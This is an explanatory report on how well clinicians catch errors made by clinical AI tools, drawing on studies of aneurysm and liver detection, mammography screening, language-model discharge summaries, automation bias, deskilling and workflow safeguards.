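About 46 of the AI's 211 flags were wrong, but the radiologists never saw the AI's results, so they had no chance to dismiss any flags. The study shows that AI could help radiologists detect more aneurysms, although the article's headline says that it does. Detection would rise by the reported 39% only if radiologists accepted all 55 extra correct flags, and they would also have to reject the wrong ones to avoid more false alarms. In the aneurysm experiment described earlier, inexperienced readers often failed to reject wrong flags.

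The 195 cases in the table are the 140 that radiologists reported plus the 55 that only the AI found. Aneurysms that both missed aren't counted, so the true sensitivities are probably lower. For the same reason, radiologists appear to have caught all 30 of the AI's misses.

AuntMinnie's *AANS* reports a similar result for a different product, RapidAI's aneurysm software, on 11,694 scans. The software or the radiologists flagged 1,206 scans, of which 524 had a confirmed aneurysm. The software found 460 of those and the radiologists found 372. The other 682 flagged scans were false alarms by the software or the radiologists, so checking every flag properly would take a lot of work.

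A trial in which radiologists see the flags would be more informative. Jinling Hospital in China sponsors one, the *IDEAL Study*, which compares diagnosis using real aneurysm software with diagnosis using a sham version.

### Liver lesions: AI as a backstop

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale AI-guided liver malignancy diagnosis*, tested software called LiON as a safety net for liver tumours on CT scans. *AI safety net catches missed liver tumors* (Yesil, 2026), a summary of the study, gives the main results, which come from 10,333 patients in routine care. LiON served as an extra reader, and it and the radiologists together found 51 previously missed lesions, 15 of them malignant. Radiologists amended 37 reports, and 22 cases went to a team of specialists or led to a change in treatment.

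Finding fifteen malignant tumours among 10,333 patients, or about one in 690, seems well worth it if the number of false flags is manageable. Yesil doesn't report that number or how many false flags radiologists dismissed. The number can't be worked out from the reported AUROC of 0.952 alone, because it depends on the threshold. At a specificity of 95%, for example, there would be 500 false flags among 10,000 patients without a malignant tumour, or about ten for each overlooked lesion.

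Radiologists may also have wrongly rejected some correct flags. The number of lesions found exceeded the number of amended reports by 14. This could be because some reports covered two lesions or because a harmless cyst didn't need an amendment, but a radiologist could also have looked at a real lesion and disagreed with the software.

The trial had no comparison group. According to Veeva's *Interventional AI-human collaboration for liver tumor diagnosis*, it also excluded scans with poor image quality or missing phases, on which both the software and the radiologist are more likely to make mistakes. Shengjing Hospital in China plans a randomised trial that counts missed malignant lesions with and without AI, according to Tundra Space's *Pragmatic RCT of AI-Assisted Reading for Malignant Hepatic Lesions on CE-CT*.

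### Discharge summaries in an emergency department

The clearest measure of how often clinicians catch AI errors in routine care comes from AI that writes text. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in a children's emergency department. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children to a discharge summary made from the usual templates or one that a language model drafted and a doctor then edited and signed. The analysis covered 117 of the children, 58 of them with AI drafts.

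Doctors removed 18 of the 22 statements that the model had added without support in the record (82%). They corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that it had spelled out wrongly (27%). Across both types, they caught 24 of 44 errors (55%).

The difference makes sense, because a doctor who has just examined a child will probably notice a symptom the child never had, while a wrongly expanded abbreviation looks like ordinary medical prose. "MS", for instance, can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, and either reads smoothly in a sentence. To catch the mistake, the doctor has to check the original note, which the draft was supposed to make unnecessary.

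Doctors edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts. A hospital that counted edits would have concluded that they were reviewing carefully, which was only partly true. None of the 117 final records contained a discrepancy that reviewers rated as seriously consequential, but with only 58 AI drafts, the true rate for AI-drafted records could still be as high as 5%.

Emergency doctors may have let so many wrong abbreviations through because they work under time pressure. But the trial didn't compare hurried doctors with unhurried ones, so it can't show how many more errors they would have caught with more time.

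### Why the trials look better than the experiments

Wrong AI outputs usually made clinicians' decisions worse in the experiments, but in the screening studies radiologists with AI found more cancers than those without it. Both results can be true because the experimenters included many errors in their test sets that are rare in practice.

In the NHS experiment, the AI missed a cancer on 14 of 60 mammograms. In PRAIM's AI group, only 20 of the 1,679 cancers found, about 1%, were on mammograms the software had tagged normal. If radiologists catch only half of such misses, another 20 cancers go undetected, far fewer than the 204 diagnosed after alerts. A screening programme can therefore do well even if its radiologists are poor at catching the AI's misses, as long as the AI rarely misses a cancer.

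That condition won't hold everywhere. In the Swiss simulation, if radiologists had caught half of the cancers that the software missed on Philips machines, almost a fifth of the women with cancer would still have gone undiagnosed. MASAI used a single make of machine, and 14 of its 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience, so its results provide little evidence of how a less experienced team would perform with a badly calibrated tool.

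Both screening studies also covered an early period of use. Hernström and colleagues suggest that growing trust in the AI may be one reason the increase in cancer detection rose from 20% in the interim analysis to 29% in the full trial. Lång and colleagues warn that evidence of safety could lead radiologists to rely on AI too much over time. Trust could have both effects, since a radiologist who trusts the software will accept more of its correct flags and question fewer of its low scores.

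Outside screening, the fullest count of wrongly accepted and wrongly dismissed flags is still the one for the Johns Hopkins sepsis alerts.

### Why incident reports are rare

Few public reports describe an AI error that passed a reviewing clinician and then harmed a patient. This is weak evidence that such errors are rare, because someone must notice the harm and connect it to the software before they can report it.

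Suppose an AI tool fails to mark a small aneurysm, the radiologist clears the scan, and the aneurysm bursts three years later. Anyone who reopens the old scan will see that the radiologist missed the aneurysm. To learn that the AI missed it too, they would need its output from that day, which may not have been archived if the tool found nothing. The hospital would probably record a missed diagnosis under the radiologist's name.

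Wrongly accepted flags are even less visible. If the AI wrongly flags a scan and the patient has an unnecessary follow-up MRI, the MRI looks like cautious care, so nobody files an incident report.

Reporting rules don't capture all AI errors. The FDA requires manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions linked to their devices, and hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries, but individual doctors report voluntarily. A model with 95% sensitivity that misses one in 20 patients with the condition is working as specified, so a miss may not look like a malfunction. The reporting rules don't cover decision-support software that the law doesn't count as a device, and they may not cover many length-of-stay forecasts. National safety investigators and patient-safety organisations such as ECRI in the United States can investigate more widely, but they also depend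 on someone suspecting that the software was at fault.

Near misses are documented even less often. The nurse who refused to give a dialysis patient fluids after a sepsis alert told a magazine about it, which is how the case became public. In the discharge-summary trial, 16 wrongly expanded abbreviations passed a doctor's review and stayed in children's records. None had serious consequences, so probably none would have prompted an incident report. They were found only because researchers compared the drafts with what the doctors signed.

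## When does a second check reduce errors, and why does it fail?

Suppose 1,000 patients have a lung nodule that needs treatment. An AI tool misses the nodule in 50 of them, and a clinician working without the tool would miss it in 200. The number of patients they both miss is 50 multiplied by the share of those 50 that the clinician also misses.

| How the clinician's misses relate to the AI's | Share of the AI's misses she also misses | Patients both miss |
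|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 20% | 10 |
| Partly the same | 60% | 30 |
| She accepts every AI result | 100% | 50 |

If the clinician accepts every AI result, her review catches none of the AI's errors. Only 50 patients go undiagnosed, compared with 200 when she works alone, but all of that improvement comes from the AI. A hospital that only compared its results before and after buying the tool could wrongly conclude that its clinicians were catching the tool's errors.

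The table assumes that the clinician accepts every correct flag. If her misses are unrelated to the AI's, the AI finds 190 patients she would have missed on her own. If she dismisses half of those flags, 95 of these patients go undiagnosed, along with the 10 that both miss. That makes 105 missed patients, more than twice as many as the AI would miss without her. Her review reduces missed findings only if she catches more findings that the AI missed than she loses by rejecting correct flags.

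An overlap of 60% is realistic. In the NHS mammography experiment described earlier, a typical reader working alone missed 29% of the cancers that the AI had missed. With the AI's output on screen, the reader missed 61% of them. If the AI missed cancer in 50 patients, the reader would also miss it in about 15 of them when working alone and about 30 when shown the AI's output.

### Hard cases

Two readers' errors are independent if one reader's chance of missing a patient is the same whether or not the other missed that patient. This rarely holds in medicine, because some patients are harder for any reader to diagnose. For example, 200 of the 1,000 patients might have faint or unusual findings.

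| | Patients | AI misses | Clinician misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to diagnose | 200 | 40 (20%) | 120 (60%) | 24 |
| Easy to diagnose | 800 | 10 (1.25%) | 80 (10%) | 1 |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 | 200 | 25 |

Within each group the errors are independent, and the totals are the same as before, but the AI and the clinician now miss 25 of the same patients instead of 10. In general, the share of patients that both miss equals the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance, which measures how far the two miss rates rise and fall together from patient to patient. Here that is 0.05 × 0.20 + 0.015 = 0.025. If the patients who are hard for the AI were easy for the clinician, the covariance would be negative, and the check would catch more of the AI's errors than if the errors were independent.

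Software engineers ran into this problem in the 1980s. Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on each of 27 independently written versions of a program, and the versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites this experiment as a precedent.

Amoei and colleagues apply the idea to clinicians and large language models. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often the two are wrong on the same cases. In their invented example, a hospital tests both on 1,000 cases. Only the clinician is wrong in 8.0% of cases, only the model in 6.0%, and both in 1.5%, so their total error rates are 9.5% and 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases (9.5% × 7.5%), about half the rate in the example.

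That is a difference between 7 cases and 15, which is hard to detect reliably. Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital might reject a model whose overlap is more than 1.2 times what would be expected if the errors were independent. They calculate that a pair with independent errors would clearly pass in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and in 60% of audits with 20,000.

There is some evidence that people and models make different mistakes. Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison on 2,133 written cases in which physicians' errors differed more from the models' errors than the models' errors differed from one another. A doctor may therefore be a better check on a language model than a second language model. But Amoei and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians working with a model did not reliably do better than the more accurate of the two alone.

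In mammography, the cancers that AI misses seem to overlap only partly with those that radiologists miss. Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, studied 729 breast cancers in Australian women whose previous mammogram two radiologists had reported as normal. Experts reviewed those earlier images and judged that the radiologists had overlooked a visible cancer in about a quarter of the women. The better of two AI models detected 83.0% of these cancers and 89.5% of the others, so it was about 1.6 times as likely to miss a cancer that radiologists had overlooked. The same model also did slightly worse when two experts disagreed about exactly where the cancer was (90.8%) than when they agreed almost perfectly (95.5%).

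It is doubtful that the AI would have found most of the cancers that two radiologists overlooked, as these figures imply, because the model also detected about 89% of the cancers that the experts couldn't see on the earlier mammograms even with the pathology report. Most likely, the software analyzed the later mammograms, on which the cancers had grown. If so, the study shows that some cancers are hard for both radiologists and AI to detect, but not that AI would have caught the overlooked ones in time.

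### Rare errors and rare disease

When an AI tool is accurate, searching for its misses takes a lot of work and finds few errors. In the earlier example of 10,000 chest scans, a radiologist who spent one extra minute on each unflagged scan would need 124 hours to find at most five missed nodules. Agreeing with the AI on those scans would take no extra time and miss only those five. Even conscientious reviewers struggle to stay alert for weeks under these conditions.

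The share of patients with disease also changes how a reader judges each image. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues gave radiologists 758 mammograms without telling them that half came from women with cancer. Reading without AI, they recalled 81% of the women with cancer and 33% of those without it. The radiologists who had read the same mammograms in routine screening, where cancer is rare, had recalled 61% of the women with cancer and 2% of those without it.

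Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually realised how many cancers the list contained and subconsciously became more willing to recall women. This is plausible, but it may not explain the whole gap. The two groups were different people, the study's radiologists had no earlier images or patient history, and no healthy woman had to come back for tests because of their decisions.

Part of such a shift is sound reasoning, because a suspicious finding, like an AI flag, is more likely to indicate disease where disease is common. Suppose a certain kind of shadow is 20 times as common in women with cancer as in women without it. If half the women on the list have cancer, a woman with this shadow has a 95% chance of having it. Her chance is about 9% in ordinary screening and roughly 0.4% in a group like the low-scoring women in the MASAI trial. A radiologist is right to worry less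 about the shadow in the last group.

All of the AI's misses are in the group it rated as low risk. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues expect radiologists to become less sensitive when reading such a group, though their experiment tested only a list with many cancers. If low expectations raised the clinician's miss rate among unflagged patients from 20% to 40%, the number of patients missed by both her and the AI would rise from 10 to 20 of the 1,000. This could happen even if she saw no mark or score, as long as she knew which group the scan came from.

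### Seeing the answer first

People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, a tendency psychologists call anchoring. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues had their radiologists reread the 758 mammograms six weeks later, this time with AI. The radiologists' sensitivity and specificity are based on their final decisions after discussion.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
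| Radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

With AI, the radiologists' sensitivity and specificity both moved towards the AI's. They found 16 cancers they had previously missed, but missed 39 they had previously found. The large gain in specificity could well be worth the additional missed cancers in some programmes, but it came from adopting the AI's standard for what looks suspicious.

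The AI had most influence where the radiologists were unsure. Two radiologists read each mammogram. The first readers dropped 30% of the suspicions they had rated 3 on a five-point scale, but only two of the 106 they had rated 4 or 5. Of the 66 suspicions they dropped in total, 25 were cancers. Images that radiologists find doubtful may be hard for the AI too, so readers may defer to it most when its answer is least reliable.

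Average reading time fell from 21 to 13 seconds with AI, as one would expect if readers searched less and agreed with the AI instead. But Al-Bazzaz and colleagues note that reading time rose from 63 to 72 seconds in another study, so AI doesn't always make reading faster.

Amoei and colleagues report that, in the trial mentioned earlier, incorrect advice from a language model lowered physicians' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points despite 20 hours of training in AI literacy.

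Models can also be anchored, which matters if a hospital uses AI to check doctors. In another trial that Amoei and colleagues cite, a language model gave every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48% of sampled cases when it answered after the clinician, but in only 3% when it answered first. The sample had only 58 cases, but the gap is very large. A doctor who gets her own list back may take it as independent confirmation.

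### What hospitals learned from checking medicines twice

Hospitals used second checks for decades before they bought any AI. Many require two nurses to verify a medicine before giving it, especially if the drug is dangerous. In an independent check, the second nurse works from the prescription without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse says what to expect, for example "this is 5 mg of morphine", and the second confirms it. A clinician who sees an AI flag before looking at the scan is doing something close to a primed check.

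In 2016, researchers observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses of medicine at a children's hospital in Sydney. Hospital policy required an independent check for 3,563 of those doses and included detailed instructions for doing one.

| What the nurses did when policy required an independent check | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

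Two nurses took part in checking more than 90% of doses, so the hospital's records could have shown excellent compliance. But the error rate was about the same with a double check (72 errors per 100 doses) as without one (71 per 100). Both rates are high because the researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except wrong timing. Each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, which added up to about 133 hours of nursing time a day across the hospital.

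Results were better when nurses chose to ask for a check. Checks were optional for 1,577 doses, and nurses asked for one for 416 of them. Those doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for the rest, and the difference remained significant after adjustment for the nurse, the patient and the setting. Perhaps nurses asked when they were unsure, so both people paid attention, or perhaps the nurses who asked were more careful in general. Nearly all the optional checks were also primed, so a primed check isn't always useless. The researchers saw only 43 independent checks in total, too few to test whether they work better.

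Other research doesn't settle whether a second check reduces errors. In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019) found 13 studies, three of them good quality. One of those linked double checks to fewer errors, one found no significant association, and one measured only how often staff followed the policy. None of the 13 studies measured harm to patients, and only three of the 13 reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones.

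The good-quality study that found no significant association was a small simulation with 43 pairs of nurses and two planted errors. Every pair that did a double check noticed the wrong drug, compared with 54% of the other pairs. Only 33% of the double-checking pairs noticed the wrong dose, compared with 9% of the others. The two groups handled different drugs, so these differences may not be due only to the double check. The wrong dose was probably harder to notice because a nurse has to redo a calculation to find it, whereas she can read a drug's name off the label. Observers at another children's hospital found that nurses completed most steps of the double check at least 90% of the time but checked the dose calculation only 30% of the time.

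In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving an opioid, hospital staff carried out a median of one of the seven items in the double check. They still spotted or avoided a median of six out of eight errors and hazards, so someone who skips the formal procedure may be paying attention in other ways. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, lists the main obstacles to double-checking as interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded wards, having no second nurse available and believing that the risk is low. All of these except the lack of a second nurse also apply to a doctor reviewing AI output.

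The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American safety organisation, replied to Koyama and colleagues in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*. ISMP accepts that good studies are scarce but argues for keeping independent checks and using them judiciously. The Sydney results fit this fairly well, since checks seemed to help when nurses used them selectively, but those checks were hardly ever the independent kind that ISMP recommends.

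### Reviewers who disagree about what an error is

A reviewer may leave an AI error in place because she doesn't think it is an error. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had AI systems make step-by-step decisions about tests, treatment and discharge for past patients. In a pilot, ten people with clinical backgrounds rated the same 50 decisions, which a language model had already judged faulty.

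Chen and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 if raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was 0.28 for whether a decision contained an error, 0.16 for whether it could cause moderate or severe harm, and 0.04 for whether it was unacceptable. With a kappa of 0.28, if the ten raters called half the decisions errors, two of them would agree 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If they called 80% of the decisions errors, two of them would agree 77% of the time, compared with 68% by chance. The pilot used only decisions that already looked faulty, and raters might have agreed more on a mixture of good and bad decisions.

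Raters also agreed more on simpler questions. In the main part of the study, three raters assessed each decision. Their agreement, measured on a similar scale, was 0.63 on whether the final diagnosis was acceptable but only 0.28 on whether an intermediate decision was clinically sound.

This also makes advice about treatment or discharge harder to check than an imaging flag. If a hospital measures how often its staff correct bad treatment advice, the result will depend partly on who judges the advice. Chen and colleagues cite a real deployment in which 67 of 115 harmful AI recommendations (58%) ended up in the final clinical documentation. Some clinicians may have been careless, but others may have read the recommendation and thought it was reasonable.

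Noticing an error also doesn't always fix it when the AI keeps advising on the same patient. Chen and colleagues tested this on 150 faulty decisions. When they told the system only that its decision was rejected and it should reconsider, it corrected the error in 24.8% of cases, about the same as with no feedback (24.0%). Explaining the problem and the right action raised this to 73.6%. But after 30.2% of the explained corrections, the system soon made a new, potentially unsafe decision, compared with 19.7% after a bare rejection. A doctor who sees her correction accepted may have less reason to closely check the system's recommendations the next day.

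### Loss of skill

The clinician in the opening example would miss 200 patients on her own, but she could miss more if she always works with AI and gets less practice without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. AI can mark suspected growths on the live video.

Sánchez describes a 2025 study in which Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. In the later period, the doctors were using AI for some patients but not for others. The share of these colonoscopies without AI in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval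 1.6 to 10.5).

If the same relative fall applied to the clinician in the example, she would miss about 370 patients instead of 200. Even if her errors stayed independent of the AI's, the number of patients missed by both would rise from 10 to about 18.

The main objection is that the two periods were not randomly assigned. Sánchez points out that the patients may have differed between them, and that the season or an existing trend could explain some of the decline. Three months is also too short to show whether the decline would continue, level off or reverse.

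A later trial in Norway found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
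|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

In both the experienced and the less experienced group, doctors' results after they stopped using AI did not differ significantly from their results before they started. The less experienced doctors did better while using AI, but almost none of the gain remained after they stopped, once the results were adjusted for differences between patients. Of the six experienced doctors, three found fewer polyps after they stopped using AI and three found more.

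The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. The Norwegian result also does not rule out a smaller decline, since the confidence interval for experienced doctors extends down to a detection rate of about 23%. AI hadn't helped those doctors find more polyps, so perhaps they never relied on it much.

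Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection without AI held steady after they began using AI. That study lasted three years, so the experience doctors gained during it could have masked some loss of skill. The Norwegian trial has the same weakness, particularly for the less experienced doctors, who had been in the study for almost two years on average by its last phase.

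None of these studies followed doctors who had trained with AI from the start. The doctors in Norway had all done at least 100 colonoscopies, and those in Poland were already experienced. In *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026), an executive at the American hospital group Banner Health warns that AI may be quietly eroding clinical skills. Trainees could be at greater risk than the doctors studied, because a doctor who has always had the marks on screen may never learn to find what the AI doesn't mark.

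## Which changes to the workflow help, and how can a hospital tell that its check works?

Seeing the AI's answer before forming their own view draws clinicians towards that answer, and always working with the AI may leave them less able to work without it. A hospital can address both problems by having clinicians record their own view before showing them the AI's answer.

### Recording a view before seeing the AI's

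This is the second-reader arrangement, but the clinician also has to enter a diagnosis or rating before the software shows her the AI's result. She can then keep her answer or revise it.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters if physicians consult AI before or after making their own diagnosis. Seventy US physicians had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases using a customised version of the language model GPT-4. The trial randomly assigned 27 to see the AI's diagnoses first and 43 to write down their own first. The answers those 43 gave before seeing the AI's were used to measure performance without AI.

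| | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physician without AI | 75% | Not reported |
| Physician's view first, then the AI's | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI's view first, then the physician's | 85% | 631 seconds |
| AI alone | 87% | – |

The three-point gap between the two orders could easily be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. But physicians who saw the AI's view first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

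That may not count against recording a view first. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so physicians who moved towards its answer usually did better. An independent first view should matter most when the AI is wrong, but the scores don't separate those cases.

Clinicians may also abandon a view after recording it. In the Milan mammography study described earlier, radiologists who rated each image before seeing the AI's rating still replaced a correct rating with the AI's wrong one about a third of the time.

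As mentioned earlier, the model in the trial by Everett and colleagues often repeated the physician's diagnoses when it answered second. The physicians had pasted their own answers into the software along with the case, and telling the model to ignore those answers didn't fully prevent the repetition. A hospital can avoid the problem by running the AI on the case alone and hiding the result until the clinician has answered. Imaging software that receives only the scan already works this way.

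Recording a view first took about a minute longer per case, though this difference could be due to chance. Excluding six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions increased the difference to 92 seconds and made it statistically significant. A quick rating of a scan should take much less time than a written diagnosis.

The first answers also make it possible to count how often physicians do better or worse after seeing the AI's view. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

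### Prompts that force reflection

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick acceptance of an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to fields such as medicine and aviation, with examples including checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and having to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. In hospital software, the "accept" button could stay disabled until the clinician enters another possible explanation for the finding.

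Experiments with these prompts have had mixed results. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), an overview of research on how people use AI advice, lists cognitive forcing among the methods with a positive effect, while several other methods had no effect or a negative one. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that in one-off decisions, forcing prompts reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do. But it also cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatry, and none of the three forcing prompts tested reduced bias from the AI's recommendations. The prompts failed particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, who may need them most. *Who Does What* cites findings that forcing prompts can make automation bias worse, and it also mentions alert fatigue among physicians.

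One possible reason is that a prompt slows the clinician down without giving her anything new to check. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task unaided. If the same is true of prompts, a prompt that opens last year's scan beside the new one should work better than one that asks "Are you sure?"

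*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* notes that users often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. Prompts also take time. In the earlier example of 10,000 chest scans, a 15-second prompt on each of the 2,570 flags would take almost 11 hours and would not help clinicians catch findings the AI missed.

The safety net in Germany's PRAIM study was a much more selective prompt, alerting radiologists about fewer than 1% of the women in the AI group. But this kind of prompt only encourages radiologists to change their reading to match the AI's, so it can't help them catch cancers that the AI missed.

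### When the AI stays silent

Developers usually use simulation to test selective prediction, in which a model withholds its least certain answers. They take the answers clinicians gave without AI, substitute them wherever the model would have withheld its own, and calculate the combined accuracy. This method assumes that clinicians who know the AI has withheld an answer decide as they would without AI.

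Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested that assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), with 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of them. They worked without AI on the first three patients. For the other six, one group saw the AI's score for every condition, and the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of any score the researchers had chosen to withhold. The table covers only the conditions where the AI's prediction was wrong, apart from a few correct predictions included on purpose.

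| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated, among conditions the patient didn't have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Left untreated, among conditions the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the wrong predictions removed almost all of the extra unnecessary treatment but none of the extra missed treatment. With those predictions withheld, clinicians failed to treat 11 more of every 100 conditions that needed treatment than they did without AI, about as many as when they saw the wrong predictions. Jabbour and colleagues point out that in respiratory failure, missing a treatment may do more harm than giving an unnecessary one.

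The clinicians seem to have taken a missing score as reassurance. Suppose a patient has both heart failure and pneumonia, and the screen shows a high score for heart failure and none for pneumonia. The clinician may conclude that the AI found no pneumonia. She may also think of heart failure more readily because it is on the screen. Jabbour and colleagues offer both explanations. Everyone in this group had to tick a box acknowledging that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", so explaining the message once wasn't enough.

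Experience with decision-support tools may help. The share of conditions left untreated rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used one in practice, and by only two points among those who had. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

The experiment favored selective prediction in one respect, because the researchers knew the true diagnoses and could withhold every wrong prediction. In practice, a hospital would have to rely on the model's confidence to decide which predictions to withhold, so clinicians would still see the wrong predictions made with high confidence.

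Withholding all of the AI's output might work better than withholding part of it. Jabbour and colleagues cite a wildlife conservation experiment in which people saw either all of the output or none of it, and withholding it did reduce the harm from wrong answers. A hospital could likewise hide all three scores whenever one is doubtful, but the clinician would lose the correct scores too.

### A second model that estimates confidence

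Hospitals usually can't see how a commercial AI product reaches its results, but they can run other models on the same scan and count how many agree with it. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) describes a Stanford system that does this for software that checks CT scans for brain bleeds. Five models with different designs read each scan, and the radiologist sees what share agree with the main software. She can have more confidence in the result if all five agree, and can look more closely or ask a colleague if none do.

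Fang and colleagues used nearly 3,000 scans to weigh the errors these warnings could catch against the false alarms they would cause. When the main software had found a bleed, the benefit clearly outweighed the false alarms, however common bleeds were. When it had found none, the warnings helped a little where bleeds were common, but the false alarms often outweighed the benefit where bleeds were rare.

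In the chest-scan example, suppose the extra models trigger warnings on 80% of the main tool's wrong results and 5% of its correct ones (invented figures).

| Main tool's result | Warnings that are right | Warnings that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2,570 flags | 1,980 false alarms | 5 real nodules |
| 7,430 scans without a flag | 4 missed nodules | 371 healthy scans |

Nearly every warning on the flagged scans is right, but on the others the radiologist would have to recheck about 94 scans to find each missed nodule. That might be worthwhile for a dangerous condition, and it is far less work than rereading all 7,430. But if she gets used to false warnings, she may dismiss the four that are right.

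The extra models also tend to fail on scans that radiologists find hard, such as those with very faint bleeds, so they help least when radiologists most need it. They performed unevenly across sex, age and racial groups, and a hospital needs labelled scans to train them for each new use. It would take a separate trial to find out how radiologists respond to the warnings in practice.

### Sending disagreements to another clinician

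When a clinician and the AI disagree, someone else can decide. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* lists second opinions among the methods that helped in experiments. In PRAIM, the consensus conference gave the second opinion and rejected many of the wrong alerts that individual radiologists had accepted.

Hospitals often leave it unclear who decides when a clinician disagrees with an AI system. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps*, which develops a checklist for British hospitals preparing to use AI, found that unclear routes for escalating these disagreements were a recurrent problem. The nurse in Nevada who refused to give fluids to a dialysis patient got help only because a doctor overheard the argument. With a written procedure, the nurse would have known whom to call. For length-of-stay forecasts, a daily ward meeting can settle disagreements, as it does at Hartford.

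The time a second review takes depends on how often the AI raises false alarms. In the chest-scan example, if the radiologist disagreed with all 2,475 false flags and a colleague spent two minutes on each, the colleague would need more than 80 hours. Hospitals could send the colleague only the disagreements where the AI's score is high or the clinician is unsure, but they would risk dropping some correct flags.

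This remedy can't catch an error that the clinician and the AI both make. It also works less well if the colleague sees both answers before looking at the scan, since she may then choose between them without reading it properly.

### Training with the tool's known errors

General teaching about AI has had disappointing results. In the trial mentioned earlier, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, wrong advice from a language model misled physicians despite their training. The trial took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, and the physicians were free to ignore the model.

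Training could show doctors 20 cases that their own hospital's software got wrong, such as scars it marked as nodules or young patients whose sepsis it missed, to teach them where that tool fails and not just that AI can be wrong. There is little direct evidence that this helps. Two of the experiments described earlier first showed readers several correct AI results to build trust, so it is plausible that showing wrong ones would make readers more careful. Joseph's radiologists did learn about some of their tool's errors in monthly meetings, but nobody measured whether they then dismissed more false marks.

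This kind of training takes staff time, and doctors who have just seen 20 errors may start rejecting correct flags. Updates to the AI can also make the examples obsolete. And a hospital has to look for errors before it can use them in training.

### What to record

To measure how well clinician review works, a hospital needs to record the clinician's initial judgment before seeing the AI's output, the output itself and the final decision for each case. It also needs the correct answer for at least a sample of cases. Accept and reject buttons don't capture the initial judgment, because the clinician clicks them after seeing the AI's output.

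Suppose the AI is wrong in 100 cases, and the clinician's first view is right in 70 of them. After seeing the AI's answers, she keeps 50 of those correct views, abandons 20, and corrects none of her 30 wrong ones. Her catch rate is 50% (50 of 100), and she abandoned 29% of her correct views (20 of 70).

The two rates suggest different remedies. In 20 cases, the AI's answer led her to abandon a correct view, so the hospital might change when she sees that answer. In the other 30, she would have been wrong even without the AI, so a better-trained reader or a second reader would help more.

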